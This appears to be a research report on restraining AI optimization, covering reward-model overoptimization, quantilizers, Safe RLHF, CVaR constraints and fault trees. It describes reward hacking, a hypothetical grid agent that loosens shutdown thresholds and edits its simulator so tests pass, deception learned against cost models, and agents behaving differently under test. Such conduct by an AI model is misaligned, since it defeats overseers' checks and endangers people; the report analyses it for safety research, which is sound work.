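- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, and selecting on the measure also selects for noise. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will not get the best players.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, where hard optimization leads.
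- Causal: the measure and the goal have a common cause, so pushing up the measure does nothing for the goal.
- Adversarial: somebody manipulates the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, equates the regressional kind with the optimizer's curse, citing Smith and Winkler, and calls it the easiest kind to overcome because Bayes's rule deals with it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship changes sharply where nobody has data.

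Because of this difference, Smith and Winkler's result can explain only part of the AI problem. Under their assumptions, the chosen option is on average worse than its estimate, but if the estimates are equally noisy, it still has the highest expected value. More optimization makes the outcome fall further short of the estimate without making the outcome itself worse. To explain why more optimization might do harm, researchers needed one of the other mechanisms.

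### Measuring overoptimization

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study of models from the GPT-3 family, measured what happens when this training goes too far.

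Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its score as the true, or "gold", quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the larger model's preferences. They optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

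They needed a measure of how far optimization had moved the chatbot from its starting point, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) ÷ P₀(x)]

P(x) is the new probability of answer x, and P₀(x) is the probability before optimization. Writing d for the square root of this quantity, they found that the gold score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

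reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the benefit of optimizing and β the damage. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where optimization has produced no net gain. The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. Optimizing against larger proxies did less damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

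*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains part of the loss with the formula from the Bayesian correction. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score is the proxy score shrunk toward the average by the same ratio of variances. The paper notes that the gold score would then never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall, and the paper attributes this mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The paper cites Manheim and Garrabrant but not Smith and Winkler.

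Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

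### Heavy-tailed errors

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β × KL, where KL measures the drift and β now stands for the penalty's strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward contains errors, whether this penalty guarantees a good result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

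Suppose a system gives an answer with an enormous reward t, but only with probability c ÷ t. That adds about c to its average reward, however large t is. If the answer originally had probability p, the KL divergence from the original system is roughly (c ÷ t) × log[(c ÷ t) ÷ p]. With heavy tails, log(1 ÷ p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases. The average reward can therefore be made arbitrarily high while the system hardly differs from the original. If the large rewards are errors, the user gains nothing. With light tails, p falls so fast that the divergence does not vanish. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can make the true value arbitrarily high.

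Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a chatbot followed roughly a bell curve, which has light tails. For one of the models, it was unclear whether scores for random text also had light tails. A search for inputs with very high scores found only small gains, and these required a large KL divergence. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and other sources of reward may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

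### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat best-of-n sampling as a case of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated the prize. For this idea they cite auction research going back to a 1971 article in a petroleum journal, rather than Smith and Winkler. They prove that, for a broad class of sampling methods, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once as optimization increases. If it rises and then falls, there is one best stopping point, which their algorithm finds from a sample of true scores. In a test with 60,000 answers, where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%, a softened version of best-of-n still did about 10% better than the ordinary version from about n = 50.

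Checking a model against past data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example where a straight line fits data from randomized treatments almost perfectly. The most extreme treatment has the highest predicted benefit, but its real benefit is zero.

At MIT, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer should optimize with a given amount of preference data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

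√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The sensible K therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 40%. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and their formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

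Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimization to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. Smith and Winkler open with a similar example, but Aouad and colleagues do not cite it. Across this literature, forum posts and conceptual papers mostly credit Smith and Winkler, while experimental papers credit Goodhart, auction theorists or one another. The experimenters received the same diagnosis under another name, with the extremal mechanism added.

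In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable systems. They describe an agent that runs the software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. One condition is that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Human values are surely more regular than this condition assumes, and the paper relaxes it only partly.

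They also prove that, however little information the designers supply, optimizing some objective to a limited degree does better than not optimizing at all. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It gives a formal reason to look for a system that stops early, though it does not identify the right degree of optimization.

### Satisficing

One way to restrain a maximizer is to let it keep maximizing within constraints it may not break. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, had proposed giving up maximizing altogether. He held that people seldom find the best option because they lack the information and computing power. Instead, they set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and stop. Simon called this satisficing.

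Reinhard Selten, another economist, later described how people move their aspirations up and down as they go. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), which applies Selten's theory to AI, recounts a 2009 study of 98 programs that computer science students wrote for two search problems. The programs often changed their threshold for "good enough" during the search. For one problem, some students were told to maximize and others to copy their own habits, and the study found no significant difference between the two groups' programs.

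Satisficing does not remove the optimizer's curse. If every option is worth 0 and the estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1, the first option with an estimate above 1 will have an average estimate of about 1.53. The expected disappointment is therefore almost the same as from picking the option with the highest estimate out of ten. Lowering the threshold to 0 reduces it to 0.80. Raising the threshold can also fail to produce better choices. Kwa and colleagues model a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among actions whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, the true value of the chosen action falls back to the average for all actions as the threshold rises.

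Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised another objection on LessWrong in 2011. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, and building a machine that maximizes the same goal would easily meet that standard.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more exact way of optimizing less, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible actions and which the designers trust, such as the actions a careful person might take. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

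The safety guarantee follows from the definition, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives in closed form. An action that makes the cut has its base probability P(x) divided by q, and an action that misses it has probability 0. No action's probability therefore exceeds P(x) ÷ q. Let c(x) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the designers may not know how to measure. Then

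expected harm = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1 ÷ q) × Σ P(x) c(x)

where Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action x. Expected harm is at most 1 ÷ q times what it would be under the base distribution, however badly the value estimates go wrong.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of a flawed reward that can illustrate the effect. A generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and least acceptable output gets the highest score.

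| Rule | Chance of the bad output | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild optimization does better than no optimization and much better than full optimization. The chance of the bad output rises by a factor of exactly 1 ÷ q, so no tighter bound holds in general.

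The guarantee weakens with repetition. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million actions and q is 1%, the bound is one in 10,000 per action. Over 10,000 actions, that allows one disaster on average, or a 63% chance of at least one if the actions are independent. To keep that chance below about 1%, the base risk would have to be one in 100 million per action. The guarantee is also weaker for harm that takes several steps. If a disaster needs three unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, the base risk is one in a billion. Quantilizing each step separately can raise the probability of each action to one in 10, and the risk of disaster to one in 1,000. Designers could quantilize over whole plans instead, but would then get much less optimization for the same q.

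A quantilizer partly resolves Armstrong's objection. It can still choose to build a maximizer, but at most 1 ÷ q times as often as the base distribution would. This limit is useful only if the base distribution can be trusted, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from. Language models trained on human writing are now a candidate that barely existed in 2015. But they assign some probability to harmful actions, and nobody has measured how often those actions would lead to a disaster.

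Choosing q is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) applied quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open how such an agent could set its own threshold. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* quotes Selten's admission of a similar gap in his theory, which explains how aspirations change but not where the first one comes from.

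### Aspiration-based agents

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and colleagues developed a design that needs no base distribution. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the user gives the agent a range of acceptable results on one or more measures, and the agent must bring the expected totals into that range. The agent gets no credit for exceeding the range.

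For example, suppose the target is 10 units on average, and the agent can take an action that yields 4 or one that yields 20. Choosing the first with probability 0.625 and the second with probability 0.375 gives 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 10. In a longer task, the agent sets a new target after each step, and the algorithm ensures that the agent can still meet it in the remaining steps. Many policies usually hit the same target, so designers can favor cautious ones, such as those that change little in the agent's surroundings.

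This gives a different reply to Armstrong, because a machine that maximizes output would overshoot the target. But the agent could still build a powerful helper that does damage while hitting the target exactly. Preventing that depends on the extra safety criteria, which are rules of thumb without a guarantee like the quantilizer's. The algorithm also needs a model of each action's consequences and a task with a finite number of steps, which are easier to supply in a small test world than for an agent on the internet.

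### Lost performance

Google DeepMind considered limited optimization in its 2025 survey of safety methods, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It judged that optimizing less strongly would carry "a significant performance cost", because doing so restricts all of an agent's planning, harmless or not. It did not expect the method to be worth the lost performance.

The experiments on reward models are a partial reply, because beyond the peak, stopping earlier improves true quality and lowers only the proxy score. Stopping early helps less where the measure is good. A program that checks a mathematical proof has little error to exploit, so a developer has every reason to search as hard as possible for a proof that passes. Such a proof may also be so improbable under any distribution based on human behaviour that a quantilizer would need a q so small that the bound would be worthless.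 Marklund and colleagues similarly concede that limiting a superintelligence's capability also limits its value, since they think its great promise is that it could do what people do not know how to do.

### The penalty for drifting

Developers do limit optimization, mostly with the KL penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats limiting drift from a trusted reference model as a central defence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the penalty and overoptimization as standard material. The penalty resembles a quantilizer because both restrict how far the system may depart from a base distribution. In the three-output example, a KL penalty of suitable strength gives an average acceptability of 0.86, close to that of the best quantilizer in the table.

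A quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee than a KL limit, because it caps the factor by which the probability of any action can rise, whereas KL divergence averages over all actions. A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. A system held only to the same KL limit could raise that probability to about 38%. Training would raise it that far only if the reward strongly favoured the disaster, but the limit is meant to protect against such rewards.

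Best-of-n sampling comes closer to Taylor's design. It can only select an answer from the n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. Developers use it because it is simple and raises quality, and they seldom mention the bound.

Reinforcement-learning researchers had their own reason for using penalties like the KL penalty, which was to keep a system near the data on which its estimates were reliable, so it would be wrong to count the KL penalty as a success for Simon or Taylor. Its benefit is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the original model, though they warned that other training settings might change this.

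### Why the diagnosis spread further

Prejudice against outsiders explains little about which of these ideas was adopted. Two business-school professors described the optimizer's curse, and LessWrong readers learned of it within about five years, with credit to them. Few developers use the proposal to stop at good enough in its original form, even though it came from one of AI's founders and a researcher at an AI safety institute.

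An idea can also be overlooked for reasons unrelated to either field. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer recalls co-writing a paper that overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's and appeared a year later. That paper received three citations in 20 years. The writer concedes that Smith and Winkler's paper was better, but suspects that the later paper's title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", was also a reason.

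Missing data and commercial incentives explain more of why developers accepted the diagnosis but not the quantilizer. A developer can accept the diagnosis without giving anything up, and anyone with two reward models can test it. A quantilizer needs a base distribution with a known, very low rate of disaster, and there are no records from which to estimate that rate. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer the weaker remedy of tuning a KL penalty or stopping training early, because they can look for the point where measured quality peaks and so improve the product. A quantilizer may have to stop well short of that point to guard against a harm that the company's measurements do not show.

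## Hard constraints and worst-case optimization

Operations researchers usually maximize an objective in full, subject to constraints. Under uncertainty, these constraints can limit the average harm, the harm in the worst cases, or the harm under the least favourable assumptions the researchers consider plausible. AI researchers have adopted the first limit widely and the second more recently, mostly through reinforcement learning. In December 2025 four operations researchers proposed combining all three to govern autonomous AI.

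### A cap on average cost

A Markov decision process models a decision made in stages. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second running total, the cost, and a cap on it. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. With π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), R for total reward, C for total cost and d for the cap, the problem is

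maximize E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

In words, find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the cap.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 and does 4 units of damage on average, or a slow route, which earns 6 and does none. Average damage is capped at 1 unit per trip. Under the best policy, the robot takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, for an expected reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 and expected damage of 0.25 × 4 = 1.

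The usual way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method, which charges a price λ for each unit of cost and maximizes

E[R(π)] − λ × (E[C(π)] − d)

The algorithm raises λ while the damage is above the cap and lowers it while the damage is below. The robot prefers the fast route if λ is under 1 and the slow one if λ is over 1. At λ = 1 the two are equally good, since 10 − 4 = 6, and the robot can mix them. The final λ is also the value of relaxing the cap, because allowing one more unit of damage would add 1 to the expected reward.

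### The tail and the worst plausible case

A cap on expected loss permits rare disasters. Suppose policy A loses 1 unit in 99% of cases and 1,000 units in the other 1%, while policy B always loses 12. A's expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so a cap of 11 would allow A and rule out B.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases. If α is the share of cases that count as the tail, and F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a fraction u of cases do not exceed, then

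CVaR = (1 ÷ α) × ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

For the worst 1% of cases, A's CVaR is 1,000 and B's is 12. B's is lower for any tail up to about the worst 91%.

Both measures take the probabilities as known. Distributionally robust optimization drops that assumption. The analyst specifies a set 𝒫 of plausible probability distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the decision θ with the best result under the least favourable one:

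minimize over θ the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[C(θ, x)]

Here x is whatever the decision-maker does not control, such as demand or weather, and C(θ, x) is the resulting loss. If the chance of A's large loss could be as high as 2%, A's worst-case expected loss is 20.98.

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10.99 | 12 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 100.9 | 12 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1,000 | 12 |
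| Average if the large loss has a 2% chance | 20.98 | 12 |

A and B tie when the chance of the large loss is about 1.1%, so underestimating that chance by a tenth is enough to make A the wrong choice.

CVaR is a special case of the robust method. The average loss in the worst 10% of cases equals the highest expected loss an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any case by up to ten. For A, the adversary raises the chance of the large loss to 10%, which gives an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the same kind of limit on how much a probability can be multiplied.

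### Safe RLHF

The CMDP reached chatbots through reinforcement learning. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University credited Altman's book and described their work as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback.

In ordinary RLHF, annotators have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment. The two conflict when a user asks how to become a serial killer, because a full answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Dai, Pan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge them separately. The crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked answers to the same question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

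The group used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. They first wanted to require a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method to enforce the limit. This turned the hard constraint into a soft one, under which many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones.

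The researchers applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. For comparison, the researchers trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low or high weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness, and the middle ones still did worse than the adjustable λ, which falls once the model is safe enough.

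The drop in harmful answers is large, and because people judged the answers, the result does not rely on the cost model being right. The result may not extend beyond the test prompts, which were single questions from the same 14 categories, other open collections and the group's own attacks. The cost model is the weaker part, and in the final round it misclassified about 14% of test answers as safe or unsafe. As with reward models, optimization can exploit such errors, in this case by favouring harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. Collecting fresh labels in each round corrects some of these errors.

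ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected *Safe RLHF* as a spotlight paper in 2024. Its origin in operations research did not prevent its selection, although it was machine-learning researchers who proposed it.

### Work on the tail since 2025

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how badly caps on average cost can fail. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal among hazards, with a cap of 25 units of cost per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap. Most of the policies also exceeded the cap on average across all runs. The one algorithm that met it still had an average cost of 139 in its worst tenth of runs, and it earned about a ninth of the best policy's reward.

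Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including two driven by CVaR. In the navigation task they studied most closely, reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed at more than five times the cap. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the tail within the cap and kept the reward. The results probably differed because runs that were both safe and successful were common in the running tasks and rare in navigation. A tighter constraint can make a system choose safe and useful behaviour more often, but only if the system can already produce it.

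For language models, two papers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst strengthen the limit in *Safe RLHF*. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for sampling error during training:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K depends on how much confidence the developer wants and how many samples there are. The program then tests the trained model on prompts held back from training. If the test cannot show with enough confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is therefore capped at a level the developer chooses. But the limit still applies to the average, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes by the learned cost model, which still does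 the scoring.

The second paper, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), does address the tail. It compares the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training, and can give extra weight to the worst answers. CVaR is one possible weighting. In tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, against 93% for ordinary Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost but a lower cost in the tail, the same trade-off as choosing B over A. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons.

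Another language model compared the two versions' answers to HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts that neither had trained on. It rated the CVaR version's answer better in 28.6% of cases, ordinary Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. Those figures varied across three training runs by more than the gap between them. Two other weightings that gave more weight to the tail did better, winning by 8 to 10 points.

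Other groups have extended the original method:

- Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, apply it to models that also handle images.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the exchange between reward and cost while it writes.
- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as open-ended and proves that its algorithms converge, where earlier versions had only experimental support.
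- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Peking group's published reward and cost models as its language-model test.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from single answers to agents that use tools. The whole task has one risk budget. Before each step, the program samples several possible outcomes, assigns each a penalty, and checks whether a weighted average of the worst ones fits within the remaining budget. A risky early step therefore leaves less room for later ones. With one 70-billion-parameter model, the success rate of attacks made through the user's own instructions fell from 87.75% to 43.5%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads fell from 45.5% to 13.95%. Because so many attacks still succeed, the budget is far from a hard constraint.

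By this report's definitions, the CMDP was adopted with credit and in altered form. AI researchers kept the cap and the Lagrangian method but dropped the requirement that every answer comply. The tail-weighted versions partly restore the protection against the worst answers that this requirement was meant to provide. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they do not show how well the methods would work on frontier systems.

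### "Assured Autonomy"

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi, Wu and Xie, 2025) makes the case for operations research directly. Its four authors work in business and engineering schools in the United States, and it was accepted for publication in May 2026. The paper covers AI agents that place orders, route vehicles, assign hospital beds or balance power grids. They argue that the more freedom such a system has, the more formal structure it needs, which they call the autonomy paradox.

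They expect the role of operations research to change as autonomy grows. When people make the decisions, it serves as a solver that recommends a plan. When an AI system proposes actions under human supervision, operations research serves as a guardrail, with a program that checks each proposal against fixed limits and repairs or blocks the ones that fail. When the system runs by itself, operations research serves as the architect and is used to define which actions are allowed, what each agent may know, how to resolve conflicts between agents, and when control passes to a person.

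Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints from structural ones. A semantic constraint concerns the content of an output, such as its tone, its fairness or whether people like it. A structural constraint determines whether an action is possible or permitted. For example, a warehouse cannot ship more than it holds, and a power line can carry only so much current. Dai and colleagues consider prompts, penalties and after-the-fact filters too weak to enforce structural constraints. By their definitions, the limit in *Safe RLHF* is semantic, and they hold that semantic alignment alone cannot make an autonomous operator safe.

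Their main example is a factory that supplies a distribution centre. In each period, production cannot exceed the factory's capacity, and shipments cannot exceed its stock plus new production. Demand, delivery times and capacity are uncertain. The planner chooses the ordering policy with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable distribution in the ambiguity set. A further constraint can limit either the chance of a backlog under every distribution in the set or the CVaR of the backlog.

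Worst-case planning is a minimax stress test, in which an imagined adversary looks for the conditions that most damage the chosen policy. Engineers first define the constraints the system must never violate and how to measure loss, list the plausible kinds of change, and choose a measure of distance between distributions. They then use past periods of stress to set the size of the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions the adversary can choose from. Finally, they decide how much ordinary performance to give up for protection and set alarms for breaches of the resulting bounds.

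The alarms are needed because conditions can leave the set after deployment. In the supply chain, warning signs include repeated production at full capacity, sudden delivery delays, and factory orders that swing more than customer demand. A breach switches the system to a simple, conservative ordering rule. If breaches persist, a person must approve further commitments. The designers set the thresholds by weighing missed problems against false alarms and the reviewers' workload.

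Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues also recommend generating test scenarios with models that turn a random starting point into a scenario by a fixed rule, so that engineers can replay a failure exactly. They concede that determinism does not guarantee safety and "can also scale misspecification faster if invariants are wrong". The paper is a design and a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Its best evidence is existing practice in power grids, where planning studies simulate the loss of one component, let the operators respond, and then remove a second.

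### Two literatures with a common ancestor

*Assured Autonomy* cites neither *Safe RLHF* nor the central work on alignment. The closest works it cites are Altman's book, a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, a 2018 paper on "shielding" (using a program to block a learning system's unsafe actions), and a 2025 workshop paper on training image generators under constraints. Scott Niekum co-authored the shielding paper and also worked on both Massachusetts papers, so the two literatures share at least one researcher as well as a founding text, Altman's book.

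In the other direction, a few searches by title, which were not exhaustive, found no AI safety work that cites *Assured Autonomy*. The paper is only a year old. It also addresses operations researchers and concerns warehouses, hospitals and grids, so few AI safety researchers would have had reason to come across it. Nothing suggests that an AI safety forum or funder rejected it. Poor translation explains the lack of citations in both directions better than gatekeeping does. The CMDP had already entered AI safety because reinforcement-learning researchers used it in their own work.

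### Writing a constraint for deception

A constraint can stop an action only if something can check whether the action breaks it. Some constraints are easy to check. *SeqRoute* (2026) uses a CMDP to divide a conversation between a cheap language model and one that costs ten times as much per token (a word or piece of a word), and the program only has to count tokens to check that it is within its fixed budget.

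Harm is harder to define, and *Safe RLHF* relied on the 14 categories and the people who applied them to define it. The instructions to raters also matter a good deal. *Safe RLHF-V* instructs raters to ignore safety when judging helpfulness and to score a bare refusal 0 out of 3. Such guidelines can work when a rater can recognize the harm by reading the answer.

Deception often fails that test. A false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the system has learned and what it is trying to bring about. Raters can label the deceptions they notice, but they will mark a successful one as safe. A cost model trained on those labels would learn what raters notice, and training against it could teach a system to deceive in ways they miss. Replacing the average cost with CVaR would not help, because the model would give a successful deception a low cost, so it would never appear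 in the tail.

Pan and colleagues compute costs by combining written rules about tools, private data and outside recipients with a language model's judgment. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, writing about hospitals, argue that having one AI system check another is a weak safeguard because both may have the same data and blind spots. This is a reason to distrust the language model's judgment, and it applies to learned cost models generally.

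The written rules are more promising because they limit what an agent can do, whatever its motives. A payment system can require a person's approval for any transfer above $500, and a server can deny the agent access to its backups. In this guardrail role, the rules apply equally to honest and deceptive agents, so they need no definition of deception. They protect less well when the harmful act looks like ordinary work, such as a misleading report to a manager or a subtle flaw in a program the agent was asked to write.

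AI safety researchers treat this gap as a separate problem. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, separates defining a system's purpose from verifying that it works as specified. Operations research tools mostly help with enforcing and testing an existing specification.

### Plausible distributions for an open-ended agent

The ambiguity set raises a similar difficulty. In the supply chain, the uncertain quantities are numerical, and there are past data on them. An analyst can measure the distance between two demand forecasts by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The analyst can also use past shortages to judge how large the set should be. In a power grid, engineers can list the lines and generators that might fail.

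For a general-purpose agent, x would include any request a user might make, any web page or program the agent might encounter, and the responses of other agents and of attackers who study its defences. There is no agreed measure of the distance between a tax question and a request to move a company's database, and no long record of past crises from which to set the size of the set. A set that is too small leaves out the disaster that matters, but if it includes every conceivable disaster, the best policy may be to refuse every task. The choice between A and B depended on whether a probability was above or below 1.1%, and the available records for a new kind of agent were not enough to determine which.

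Unlike a storm, the agent can also undermine the stress test itself. If it can distinguish a test from real work, it might behave differently during the test. Good test results would then be weak evidence about how it will behave in deployment, however skilfully the adversary chose the scenarios.

The method could still work for narrower agents. An agent that only reorders stock has a short list of actions, measurable losses and years of demand data. *Assured Autonomy* proposes widening such an agent's authority only as engineers find signals that show when it is going wrong. The same rule would limit a general-purpose agent to a few well-understood tasks at first. That is technically possible, but it would remove much of the generality that customers buy such agents for.

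## Fault trees and quantified risk models

Engineers who cannot list every situation a system will meet can still pick one accident and work backwards to its causes. They draw a fault tree, with the accident (the "top event") at the top and the failures that could produce it below, joined by logic gates. An AND gate means that every event beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are

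AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) commonly uses fault trees to calculate the probabilities for an event tree's branches.

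### A reactor with two pumps

In an invented example, a reactor's emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power supply fails. Each pump fails 1% of the time and the power supply 0.05%. Both pumps fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, so the cooling fails about 0.06% of the time. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the containment building leaks in 10% of the cases where cooling fails, the frequency of a radioactive release is 0.001 × 0.0006 × 0.1 per year, or six releases per 100 million years. The power supply causes about five-sixths of the cooling failures, so a backup generator would help more than a third pump.

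The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one maintenance error can disable both, and this happens 0.1% of the time, the cooling fails 0.16% of the time, almost three times as often as calculated.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the rise of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to the Apollo space programme. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues treat as the landmark in their history, was the first large-scale use of fault and event trees. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Regulators returned to the method after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

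### A fault tree for superintelligence

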